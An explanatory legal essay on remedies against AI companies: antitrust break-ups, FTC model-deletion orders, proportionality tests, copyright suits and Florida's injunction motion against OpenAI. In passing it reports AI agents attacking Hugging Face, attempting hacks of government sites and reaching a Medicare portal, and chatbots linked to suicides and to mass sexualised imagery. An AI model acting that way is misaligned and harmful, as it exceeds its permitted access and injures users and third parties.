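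The Justice Department has left open whether it will appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Google is appealing and has tried to use its appeal to delay a separate trial over publishers' claims (Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*).

Federal agencies have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up a major technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. The third was the FTC's case against Meta. Judge Boasberg, who had also handled the Dakota Access case, ruled in November 2025 that the FTC had not proved a current monopoly, so he never had to consider a remedy.

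### How AT&T came apart without cutting off the phones

An antitrust case did lead to the break-up of AT&T. In the 1970s the company ran most of the local telephone service in the United States and nearly all of the long-distance service, and it made most of the equipment. The Justice Department sued in 1974, alleging that AT&T used its control of local lines to hold back competitors in long-distance service and equipment. AT&T agreed to a break-up in January 1982. On 1 January 1984 it gave up its local telephone business, which became seven independent regional companies.

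The phones kept working after AT&T was broken up. AT&T already ran local service through 22 subsidiaries with their own staff, buildings and switches, so on the first day much the same people operated much the same equipment for a new owner. The company had almost two years to prepare, including time to divide the equipment and employees that local and long-distance service shared. The regional companies had longer, until September 1986, to give most customers equally easy access to every long-distance carrier, so that people who chose one of AT&T's rivals no longer had to dial extra digits.

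The reorganisation left customers unsure whom to call about a broken phone, and some businesses waited months for new private lines. But the phone system was not shut down, and long-distance prices fell considerably in the following years.

AT&T's consent was essential to this. The company drew up the detailed plan itself and had strong reasons to make it work. A judge who imposed a split on an unwilling company would have to rely on its engineers to explain how to carry it out, and they could make every step look dangerous. Chrome would also have been harder to separate than a local telephone company, because it had never operated without Google's infrastructure.

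But AT&T consented partly under pressure. In September 1981 Judge Harold Greene had refused to dismiss the case and wrote that the government's evidence showed violations of antitrust law. AT&T also wanted to escape a 1956 decree that kept it out of the computer business. It gave up the local companies, a large but heavily regulated business, for the chance to enter this growing one. Greene insisted on changes before he approved the deal, and he supervised the new decree until Congress replaced it in 1996.

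### What an AI company could expect

A court could supervise an AI company for years after the company loses a major case. Judges supervised Microsoft for more than eight years and the telephone companies for twelve, and both Google rulings provide for six. Because AI models become outdated quickly, a six-year order would have to apply to each new model and cover the company's practices, such as how it tests a model before release or what data it collects.

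A plaintiff who wants to dismantle the company or withdraw its main product would need much stronger proof. If a chatbot had become popular partly through deceptive safety claims but mostly because it was useful, a judge who followed Mehta's approach would probably order the company to correct the claims but not to change or withdraw the chatbot. The judge would also want the plaintiff to explain why milder rules would not be enough.

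A court can try milder rules first and revisit them if they fail. In 1968 the Supreme Court told a trial judge to consider stronger measures against the United Shoe Machinery Corporation because ten years of milder ones had not restored competition. Mehta similarly said he was prepared to reconsider banning payments. This approach is tolerable when the harm is high prices or a lack of choice, but much less acceptable if people are being injured in the meantime.

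Judges may be more willing to stop a dangerous AI system than the antitrust record suggests, because both sides in an antitrust case want the product to stay available and disagree about who should control it and on what terms. Someone harmed by a chatbot may want it shut down. Breaking up the developer would not do that, since one of the new companies would inherit the model weights and could keep the chatbot running.

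## Orders to delete a model

An order to delete a model requires the company to destroy the weights, so no successor company could inherit them. The FTC devised this remedy in 2019, and Wilf-Townsend lists ten orders through January 2025 that included it. No judge tested any of them in a contested case, and none shut down a service with millions of active users.

### The FTC's orders

The first order was against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that deceived Facebook users into giving up their data and trained algorithms on it to target advertisements. The FTC ordered the company to delete the data and "any algorithms or equations" that "originated, in whole or in part, from" it. Cambridge Analytica had gone bankrupt in 2018 and never answered the complaint, so nobody argued against the clause.

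Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, trained a face-recognition model on its users' pictures and sold the technology to businesses and governments. According to Harvard's JOLT Digest, its 2021 settlement with the FTC required it to delete the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts, face data from people who had not agreed to face recognition, and the models themselves. *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data*, by the law firm Weil, explains that the order covered "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from the app and imposed twenty years of reporting duties.

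Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models, but losing them probably did the company little harm. Its app was already defunct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Photo App Settles With FTC Over Data Used for Face Recognition* (2021). The company had renamed itself Paravision and said it had already released a new model that used none of the photos.

| Defendant and year | Models it had to delete | State of the business |
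|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Ad-targeting algorithms | Bankrupt |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Face recognition | Small company that had closed the app |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Models built on data from Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children | Large company, small app |
| Ring, 2023 | Models built from reviews of customers' videos | Large camera maker owned by Amazon |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Models built on pupils' data | Education platform that had left the US market |
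| Rite Aid, 2024 | Models derived from photos of shoppers | Large pharmacy chain that had dropped the system in 2020 |
| Avast, 2024 | Models based on browsing data | Large antivirus company that had closed its data business in 2020 |
| X-Mode, 2024; Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics, 2025 | Models derived from location data | Data brokers |

The wording changed little from one order to the next. WW's clause was nearly identical to Everalbum's. Rite Aid had 45 days to delete its photos and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom". But Ring's order made an exception if deletion was "technically infeasible". In five of the ten cases the company or the product was already gone, so few people had any reason to object.

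The biggest technology companies have mostly kept their models. In 2019 the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube but let it keep the algorithms it had trained on that data, and Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented partly for that reason. In 2023 the agency accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping recordings of children's voices and using them to train Alexa. Its order limited Amazon's use of such recordings in future models but did not apply to existing models. *Disgorgement & Destruction* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Texas asked a state court to make Meta destroy its face-recognition algorithms, then settled for $1.4 billion without that requirement.

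The FTC has since become less interested in the remedy. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train face-recognition models. The settlement required no payment or deletion. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require deletion either. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote Commissioner Mark Meador saying that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out.

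Clarifai deleted 3 million photos and the models it had trained on them anyway, and certified this to the FTC on 7 April (Reuters, *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*, 2026). Public attention can evidently lead a developer to delete models even when a settlement doesn't require it, at least when the models are based on twelve-year-old photos and the developer can spare them. The FTC also still orders companies to delete data, as it did in June 2026 (Mealey's, *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach*, 2026).

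The FTC can also set aside its own orders, as it did with a 2024 consent order against Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) connects the decision to President Trump's plan for removing barriers to AI. An agency under new leadership can therefore drop a consent order without an appeal. A company that dislikes its order's terms may only have to wait for an election, although it cannot recover weights it has already deleted.

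### Where the power to order deletion comes from

No company has challenged these orders, so the FTC has never had to explain their legal basis to a judge. Rebecca Slaughter, a commissioner at the time, relied on the agency's general power to order relief "reasonably tailored" to a violation. If a company refused to settle, the FTC would probably ask a federal judge for a permanent injunction under section 13(b) of the FTC Act.

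The Supreme Court narrowed section 13(b) in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), which concerned a payday-loan business that a lower court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion. The justices unanimously held that the section allows injunctions but not disgorgement, which makes companies hand over their unlawful profits. Roberts notes that the FTC had collected $11.2 billion from wrongdoers before it lost this power. The loss made model deletion more attractive to the agency but was not the source of the idea, because the FTC had already used it against Cambridge Analytica and negotiated it with Everalbum.

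Wilf-Townsend argues that *AMG* does not affect model deletion, which involves no payment and stops the company from using the model in future. He is probably right, so the remedy's other name, "algorithmic disgorgement", is unfortunate for the FTC. A company could still object that a particular deletion is a punishment. Roberts warns that a court cannot use the remedy to punish a defendant in a civil case without the protections of criminal procedure. The objection becomes stronger the more the model's value exceeds what the company gained by breaking the law.

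Under section 503(b) of the Copyright Act, a court "may order the destruction or other reasonable disposition" of unlawful copies and of articles that someone could use to make more of them. The word "may" leaves the decision to the judge, who applies the four-part test from *eBay*. A model that reproduces a novel on request is plausibly such an article. Researchers at Google extracted more than 10,000 passages of training data word for word from ChatGPT. The statute is harder to apply to a model that never reproduces its training data.

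### Wilf-Townsend's test

The FTC's clauses generally cover any model that a company developed even partly from unlawful data. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule. He thinks the rule was reasonable against companies like Cambridge Analytica, whose algorithms apparently owed most of their value to the unlawful data, but could be grossly disproportionate for a large language model.

He illustrates the scale with Shakespeare, whose complete works come to 884,647 words, or about 1.18 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. Shakespeare's share would be

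1,180,000 / 13,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00000009, or 0.000009%

If using the plays had been unlawful, the rule would have required OpenAI to destroy a model that people mostly use for other things, such as writing code. Ordinary disgorgement takes only the profit from the wrongdoing.

Wilf-Townsend would have judges first estimate roughly how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deletion is probably appropriate. Otherwise, the judge considers how culpable the company was, and then compares the harm from keeping the model with the harm from deleting it, including harm to third parties. The judge also considers whether a milder order would be enough, such as a filter, further training or a licence fee.

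One way to estimate the data's share is to compare the model's value, V, with the value W of the same model trained without the unlawful data:

Share due to the data = (V − W) / V

The table applies the test to two invented companies.

| Step | Face-recognition start-up | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the model (V) | $10 million | $20 billion |
| Value without the data (W) | $2 million | $19.9 billion |
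| Share due to the data | 80% | 0.5% |
| Culpability | Promised users it would not use their photos | Knowingly downloaded pirated books |
| Harm from keeping the model | $6 million to the people in the photos | $150 million to authors |
| Harm from deleting it | $9 million to the company, $1 million to its customers | $4 billion to the company, $1.5 billion to users |
| Milder order | None that works | A filter and a licence fee |
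| Result | Delete | Keep |

The start-up loses at the first step. Deletion would cost more than it saves, but $8 million of the start-up's $9 million loss is value it had no right to gain from the photos. A filter would not help, because the model's whole purpose is to recognise faces.

The chatbot's developer would lose less than the full $20 billion, because it could train a replacement on its lawful data. The table's assumed losses are $1 billion for the replacement and $3 billion in sales in the meantime. The $4 billion total is still forty times the $100 million that the books contributed. The developer knew the books were pirated, so a judge could tolerate some disproportion, but Wilf-Townsend does not say how much. If a $10 million filter blocked nine-tenths of the copying, the authors' loss would fall to $15 million, which a licence fee could cover.

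A model can fail the test even when the unlawful data added almost nothing to its value. Suppose the chatbot had been trained on the medical records of ten million patients, users could extract those records, and no filter reliably prevented this. At $1,000 of harm per patient, keeping the model would cause $10 billion of harm, while deleting it would cause $5.5 billion, so the judge should order deletion.

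The estimate of value also depends on who is suing. If one newspaper's articles were removed from the training data, the model could learn about the same events from other newspapers, so each paper's share of the model's value might be 0.05%. But removing all the newspapers together might greatly reduce the model's value. A thousand plaintiffs suing separately could therefore each fail a test that they would pass as a group. Wilf-Townsend accepts that deletion might be justified if a developer had violated copyright in huge portions of its data.

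A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, objects that the test in his article would again require courts to put a price on lost privacy. Courts find this hard, and part of the appeal of deleting a model was that they did not have to do it. The objection is fair for the cases in the middle, but in the easy cases a rough guess would do, since a judge does not need to know whether the true share is 0.5% or 2%.

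Private plaintiffs and public agencies would also use deletion orders differently. A private plaintiff who wins one can sell the company permission to keep the model, as NTP in effect did when it threatened BlackBerry with an injunction. An agency cannot properly sell permission to keep breaking the law, so its order is more likely to end in actual deletion. Wilf-Townsend therefore wants agencies to take extra care before seeking a deletion order.

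### Two replies

Computer scientists and lawyers have argued that milder remedies let companies profit from unlawful data, because a company that pays a fine and deletes the data but keeps the model has kept the main benefit. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this outcome makes taking data without permission a rational business strategy whenever the expected penalty is lower than the price of a licence.

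Suppose a data licence costs $100 million, a company that takes the data without one has a 50% chance of getting caught, and the penalty is $80 million. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 80 = $40 million, so the company saves $60 million on average by breaking the law. The penalty would have to exceed $200 million for breaking the law to cost more than the licence. Wilf-Townsend agrees that a large enough fine could deter as effectively as deletion, but he doubts that existing damages are close to the right level. A fine also lets the harm continue if the model itself is causing it.

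Utsunomiya and colleagues mention an older idea that could serve as a compromise. In a 1990 trade-secrets case, an appeals court approved an injunction meant to cancel the head start that the defendant had gained from the secrets. Similarly, if a developer saved six months by not negotiating licences, a judge could suspend its model for six months. That would take away the advantage without destroying the model, though users would lose the service for something they did not do.

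Deletion may also fail as a deterrent if the company has already used the old model to train a new one. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* that once a court finds a model's training unlawful, it should presume that models derived mainly from its outputs or weights are also tainted. The developer could rebut this presumption by proving that the newer model has an independent and lawful origin. The Everalbum clause might not cover such a successor, because the company could say it trained the new model on the old one's outputs, not on anybody's photos. The Cambridge Analytica wording is broader and covers anything that "originated" even partly from the data.

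The legal scholar Christina Lee argues that deletion orders often neither target the wrongdoer nor address the harm. According to Jotwell, she distinguishes between deleting a model because of the data used to make it and deleting it because of what it does to people. She regards the second as a kind of product recall. Both are difficult because one company may supply the data, another may train the model, and hundreds more may build products on it.

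Rite Aid used a face-recognition system from outside vendors that wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The FTC ordered Rite Aid to delete models derived from its photos and to tell companies that had received the photos to do the same. A vendor's original model, trained on other pictures, could have kept misidentifying people in other shops.

The OkCupid case illustrates the other half of her argument. OkCupid broke its promises to users but paid nothing and deleted nothing under the settlement. Clarifai gave up its models even though the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing, as The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) points out. But Clarifai had benefited from the photos for years, so it was not entirely innocent. A hospital that had built a tool on Clarifai's model would have deserved much more sympathy.

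### The copyright cases

The *New York Times* has made the most ambitious request for deletion. In December 2023 it sued OpenAI and Microsoft and asked the court to order them to destroy every language model and training set that contained its articles, including all the GPT models. OpenAI says that training on the articles was fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. When Roberts described the case in 2026, the two sides were still exchanging evidence in discovery.

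Roberts doubts that the newspaper should get everything it asked for. Destroying the models completely is possible, she writes, but would usually go beyond the part that the unlawful material affected. She also notes that publishers have offered to license their work in the past, which suggests that money could compensate them. The same argument defeated MercExchange. The request may be more useful in negotiations than in a final judgment.

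The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright suit brought by writers, did not require Anthropic to delete or retrain any version of Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books could be fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files.

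Alsup's ruling also weakens Utsunomiya and colleagues' argument for deletion, which assumes that training without permission infringes copyright. If the training was lawful and only the library was unlawful, destroying the library removes the unlawful copies. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, the court denied music publishers a preliminary injunction against the use of their lyrics in training.

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich appeared to reach opposite conclusions on whether a model is itself a copy of its training data. If it is, the owner of the data can bring a claim over the weights themselves, wherever the developer trained the model.

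Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone can download. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this on 4 November. She accepted that a copy could be intangible, but held that a model that does not store or reproduce any of the pictures it was trained on is not a copy of them.

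A week later a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a society that collects royalties for German songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. The judges concluded that the model's weights contained the lyrics, that this was a form of copying even though the weights are only numbers, and that the European exception for text and data mining did not cover it. They ordered OpenAI to stop and held it liable for damages, but did not order it to destroy a model.

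The two courts disagreed partly because the facts differed. GEMA had shown that the models could recite particular songs, while in the London case both sides accepted that the weights did not store the pictures. A court could follow both decisions by treating a model as a copy only of the works it has memorised. That would favour an order to remove or block those works, for instance through machine unlearning, over an order to delete the whole model. Neither ruling settled the matter, since OpenAI appealed and Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025.

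Whether a model is a copy or an article that can produce copies matters less under American law, because section 503(b) covers both. A model that has memorised a song might count as either, but the plaintiff would still have to show a real risk of copying. In 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed Raw Story's case against OpenAI because the news site had not shown a substantial risk that ChatGPT would reproduce its articles.

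### Deleting a model because it is dangerous

All these orders and lawsuits concern data that a company allegedly had no right to collect or use. A model that helps people make weapons might have been trained entirely on textbooks that its developer had paid for. Privacy and copyright law would then give a court no grounds to order its deletion, and a plaintiff would need a law that governs what the model does.

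The FTC could call the release of such a model an unfair practice. But under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. The usefulness of a popular chatbot would therefore help its developer both when the judge decides whether the developer broke the law and when the judge chooses the remedy. Hogan Lovells reads the Rytr decision as a sign that the FTC now wants evidence of consumer harm before it uses this power, particularly against products that also have lawful uses.

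State consumer-protection acts such as Florida's could also support an injunction in principle, as could public nuisance law, which lets a state ask a court to end a danger to the community. To use nuisance law, however, the state would have to persuade a judge to extend it to software. Ordinary product-liability lawsuits mostly lead to payments.

Recall laws fit the problem better. According to Jotwell, Lee points out that a recall depends on a pattern of hazardous defects and does not require proof that the manufacturer did anything wrong. Regulators can also escalate gradually, from warning labels and repairs to an end to production and refunds. The United States has such laws for cars and household goods but no general one for AI models. The European Union's AI Act lets authorities order the withdrawal or recall of AI systems, which means taking them off the market or out of service but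 not necessarily destroying the weights.

A plaintiff would also have to explain why suspension is not enough, because a suspended model produces no output. Deletion protects against theft of the weights and against the risk that the company might quietly restart the model. But it also prevents researchers from finding out what went wrong, and it may destroy evidence that other victims need for their own lawsuits. The case for deletion would be strongest if someone had already tried to steal the weights, or if the developer had restarted the model in defiance of an earlier order.

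## What courts have done when asked to stop AI systems

Courts have occasionally stopped AI systems, though mostly ones that few members of the public would miss. Perez counted such cases in the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. Of the 1,213 incidents he analysed, the system was stopped in 241, and a court order stopped it in 41 of those (17% of the stops and 3.4% of all the incidents).

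Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 incidents, and government agencies ordered a stop in 58. Platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34, and automatic cutoffs worked in 32. Of the 41 court orders, 28 rested on public law, such as constitutional or administrative law, and 13 on private law, such as contract. Public law mainly restrains governments, so many of these orders probably concerned a government body's use of AI rather than a product like ChatGPT.

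### How reliable the count is

Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify 1,400 incidents under the same written rules. He dropped 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. The models' classifications of what, if anything, had stopped the system matched in about 80% of the remaining incidents. They differed in roughly 240, almost six times the number of court orders. Perez settled these disagreements by a procedure he had fixed in advance, and he personally decided those involving physical harm or AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision).

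Agreement of 80% is also less impressive than it sounds. Most incidents involved no stop, so two coders who usually guessed "no stop" would often agree by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The models agreed on 80% of incidents, and Perez reports a kappa of 0.46. That implies they would have agreed on about 63% by chance, so their agreement was slightly less than halfway from chance to perfect. He also chose 24 hard incidents on which they had agreed, checked them, and changed five of the labels. If he had resolved the disputed cases the other way, the share with no stop would have risen from 80% to about 86%, leaving about 170 stops. The count of 41 court orders is therefore rough and may be too high.

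The database contains only reported incidents, half of them since 2024, and it over-represents visible harms such as deepfakes. In most incidents, probably nobody asked a judge to stop anything, so 3.4% is not the success rate of people who go to court.

Even the court orders that Perez describes did little to interrupt a service. In 2022 a Brazilian court halted face recognition in the São Paulo metro, which carries millions of passengers a day, but the trains didn't need face recognition to run. In 2020 an Italian court held that the food-delivery company Deliveroo had to change the algorithm that ranked its riders because the algorithm discriminated unlawfully. The ruling concerned a system that affected several thousand workers, but customers could still order food.

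In a third case, a court set aside one debt raised by Australia's "robodebt" system, which wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. The government had already abandoned the method by then, though Perez counts the case as a court-ordered stop.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida is asking for much more. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, brings ten counts against OpenAI and names its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The state alleges that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and collected children's data without parental consent. It also alleges negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. It blames ChatGPT for suicides, for helping mass shooters, and for addiction among teenagers. According to the state, ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, including tens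 of thousands of children under 13.

Florida had opened a criminal investigation the month before, according to a press release from its Attorney General's Office. Prosecutors had read the ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025.

Florida's argument that ChatGPT is defectively designed could limit what the state obtains. Its complaint says that OpenAI could have left out the harmful features "while still producing a generative AI chatbot". If that is right, a judge has much better reason to order changes to ChatGPT than to shut it down.

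OpenAI moved the case to federal court, which delayed it for most of the summer. According to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), the federal judge sent it back in September because he lacked jurisdiction over state consumer-protection claims, even those based on a violation of federal law. Florida filed its motion for a temporary injunction on 28 September. Stan lists what the state asked for.

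| Order sought | What users would notice | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No new models without independent safeguards | Nothing at first | Deciding which safeguards are enough |
| No ChatGPT for minors in Florida | Teenagers lose access, and adults may have to prove their age | Minors' free-speech rights |
| No data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards | Very little | Finding out who is under 13 |
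| No false claims about safety, reliability or accuracy | Very little | Deciding which claims are false |
| No human-like manner, including the first person | A different tone | Proving that the manner causes the harm |
| No prolonging of conversations to keep users engaged | Shorter conversations | Telling a useful follow-up question from a manipulative one |

The first order is the most ambitious and fits the lawsuit least well. The June complaint did not ask for a halt to development, and judges usually expect an early order to resemble what the plaintiff ultimately seeks. The state's new evidence also has little to do with Florida consumers. It includes an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI model host Hugging Face, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian Medicare portal. The motion also cites a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security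 researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Walker and Lotz note that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

The orders about ChatGPT itself fit the complaint better, but OpenAI may not be able to carry out some of them reliably. Perez found 18 incidents in which a chatbot or similar system led to physical harm that no technology yet existed to stop, mostly self-harm or harm from medical advice. An age check wouldn't keep out every minor either, but a judge could at least tell whether OpenAI had introduced a serious one.

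### "Tie them to the mast"

Florida argues in its motion that OpenAI's leaders have already endorsed what the state is asking for. It writes that they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", as Odysseus had his crew do so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checkpoints as models become more capable. According to Perez, Altman endorsed the proposal the same day and committed OpenAI to the evaluators.

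These statements should help Florida in the balance of hardships, because OpenAI can hardly say that outside evaluators would ruin it after volunteering to have them. But Amodei proposed that several companies act together, and an order against OpenAI alone would let the others pull ahead. OpenAI's spokesman made much the same point in his reply, calling for rules covering "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

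OpenAI had also paused the training of its most capable models when Florida filed its motion. A defendant that has already stopped can argue that no order is needed, but it can also start again whenever it likes. OpenAI later reported that its pause had ended on 1 October, three days after the filing.

The judge has apparently not ruled. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), an entry in a database of technology policy, lists the motion as the latest event and the case as "under deliberation".

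In October 2025 a woman in Hawaii asked a federal court to ban the use of AI throughout the state, and the judge told OpenAI to respond (Mealey's, *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order*, 2025).

### The music publishers' failed request

Courts can also refuse modest requests. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers asked Judge Eumi Lee of the federal court in northern California to stop Anthropic from using their song lyrics to train future models. They did not ask her to make Anthropic withdraw or retrain Claude, so users would have lost nothing. She denied a preliminary injunction on 25 March 2025.

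Her first reason was that nobody could tell what the order would cover. The publishers had not said how many songs they meant, and she was troubled by the "enormous and seemingly ever-expanding scope" of the list. They had also given Anthropic no definite way to check whether a lyric was on it, so a company that trains on billions of pages could have violated the order without knowing.

The publishers also failed to prove irreparable harm. They said Claude damaged their reputation, but Lee thought this complaint was mostly about lyrics in Claude's answers, and the two sides had already settled that part of the motion. They said training reduced the licence fees they could charge, but their evidence concerned lyrics websites, which do not compete with Claude. Lee added that even if they had proved a loss of fees, they had not shown that money could not make up for it.

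The law firm Farella Braun + Martel concluded, in *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*, that the obstacle was a lack of legal clarity, not technical feasibility. That describes this ruling fairly, but the publishers had avoided the technical question by not asking for retraining. A plaintiff who wants a company to remove something from an existing model would have to address that question. Lee also left open whether the training infringed copyright, so publishers with a fixed list of songs and better evidence could try again.

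### One website and one account

Amazon obtained a narrower order but soon lost it. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, whose optional assistant can shop for users. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click next. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's store, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

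In March 2026 a federal judge barred the AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's site, after indicating at a hearing that it was a close call. People could still use Comet and shop on Amazon themselves. The judge required no bond from Amazon but delayed the order for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal. The Ninth Circuit then stayed the order, so Perplexity apparently never had to obey it.

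On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (reproduced by FindLaw). The hacking law punishes "whoever" gains access to a computer without permission, which the judges took to mean a person. They considered the assistant a tool and reasoned that, on the evidence so far, the customer was the one who used it to enter Amazon's computers. They were also reluctant to read a criminal law broadly, because customers who let the assistant shop for them might then be helping to commit a crime.

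Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. Amazon said the assistant might not find customers the best price, which the judges considered an abstract injury. Its expert reportedly could not reproduce all the security risks he described. An injunction would also reduce consumer choice and "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

Other AI companies will probably quote that phrase, but the judges wrote it about conduct that was probably legal. They did not say that a new technology deserves the same protection when it breaks the law, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions in other kinds of cases. Perplexity's defence would mostly not work against Florida's claims, because they concern OpenAI's own advertising, data collection and design.

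The opinion also notes that the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, still uses a version of the sliding scale that Justice Ginsburg favoured in *Winter*. A plaintiff who raises only "serious questions" about the law can get an injunction if the hardships tip sharply in its favour, provided that irreparable harm is likely and the order is in the public interest. That could help in the many possible AI lawsuits where the plaintiff has strong evidence of danger but an untested legal theory.

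A California court has granted an even narrower order, suspending a single user's ChatGPT account. Such an order doesn't affect other users, so the public's dependence on ChatGPT gives a judge no reason to refuse it. The suspended user could still switch to another chatbot.

### When the AI company asks for the injunction

In Minnesota, the AI company was the one seeking a court order. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on 27 July 2026 to block a state law against AI "nudification", which turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude or other sexual image. Legislators had passed the law by 197 votes to 1, and it was due to take effect on 1 August. A federal judge refused xAI a temporary restraining order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September.

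The judge wrote that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). xAI had not disputed that the images do harm or that the state had an interest in preventing them. The press release cites an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. (The office was defending the law and chose which parts of the ruling to quote.)

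Legislation put Minnesota in a much easier position than Florida. xAI needed an injunction, so it had to prove irreparable harm, as the state stressed in *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026). Minnesota's legislature had also already decided that the harm outweighed any value people found in the feature. Florida has a general consumer-protection act, so it must persuade a judge to do that weighing.

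xAI's timing counted against it too. It had waited almost three months after the law passed, and the judge thought that this "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm". OpenAI could use the same argument against Florida, which let nearly four months pass between its complaint and its motion. The state has a decent answer, since the case was in federal court for much of that time and some of the incidents it cites happened after June.

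### The free-speech objection

Several of Florida's requests would restrict what ChatGPT says or who may read it, so OpenAI can object that they violate the First Amendment. The objection is especially strong before trial, because American courts are very reluctant to forbid speech in advance. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court threw out an injunction that had shut down a scandal-mongering newspaper as a public nuisance. Florida's claims also include public nuisance.

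The state would prefer to rely on *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). New York wanted to close an adult bookshop because people were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bar the closure, since the state was acting against conduct that had nothing to do with the books. An order against an AI agent that breaks into computers looks much like that case, but an order against a chatbot that talks someone into suicide is harder to classify because the chatbot does the harm with words.

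Few judges have ruled on whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to display as protected expression. Justice Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether that would still be true if the company left those choices to an AI system. Employees of a chatbot's developer choose how to train it, but they don't choose its exact words.

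The most direct ruling came from a federal court in Florida in May 2025. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old boy sued the company behind a chatbot he had talked to for months before he killed himself. Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and she let most of the lawsuit continue. But she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could review the ruling.

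The users' right may prove to be the more important part of her ruling. A judge can decide that harm to others outweighs users' losses. But if users have a constitutional right to hear what a chatbot says, the state would need a stronger justification and a more precise order, no matter how many people the chatbot has hurt.

Some of Florida's six requests would probably hold up better than others under these rules. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so an order against false safety claims should be fairly secure. Rules on collecting children's data restrict the company's conduct more than its speech. The ban on first-person language is more open to challenge because it dictates the system's wording, though the state could defend it as a rule about product design.

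It is harder to predict how courts would treat a ban on use by minors. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check their visitors' ages, because minors have no right to see that material. Most of what teenagers get from ChatGPT, such as help with algebra, is unlike pornography, so a ban on particular kinds of conversation with minors would be easier to defend than a ban on minors using the service at all.

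### What the granted and refused requests have in common

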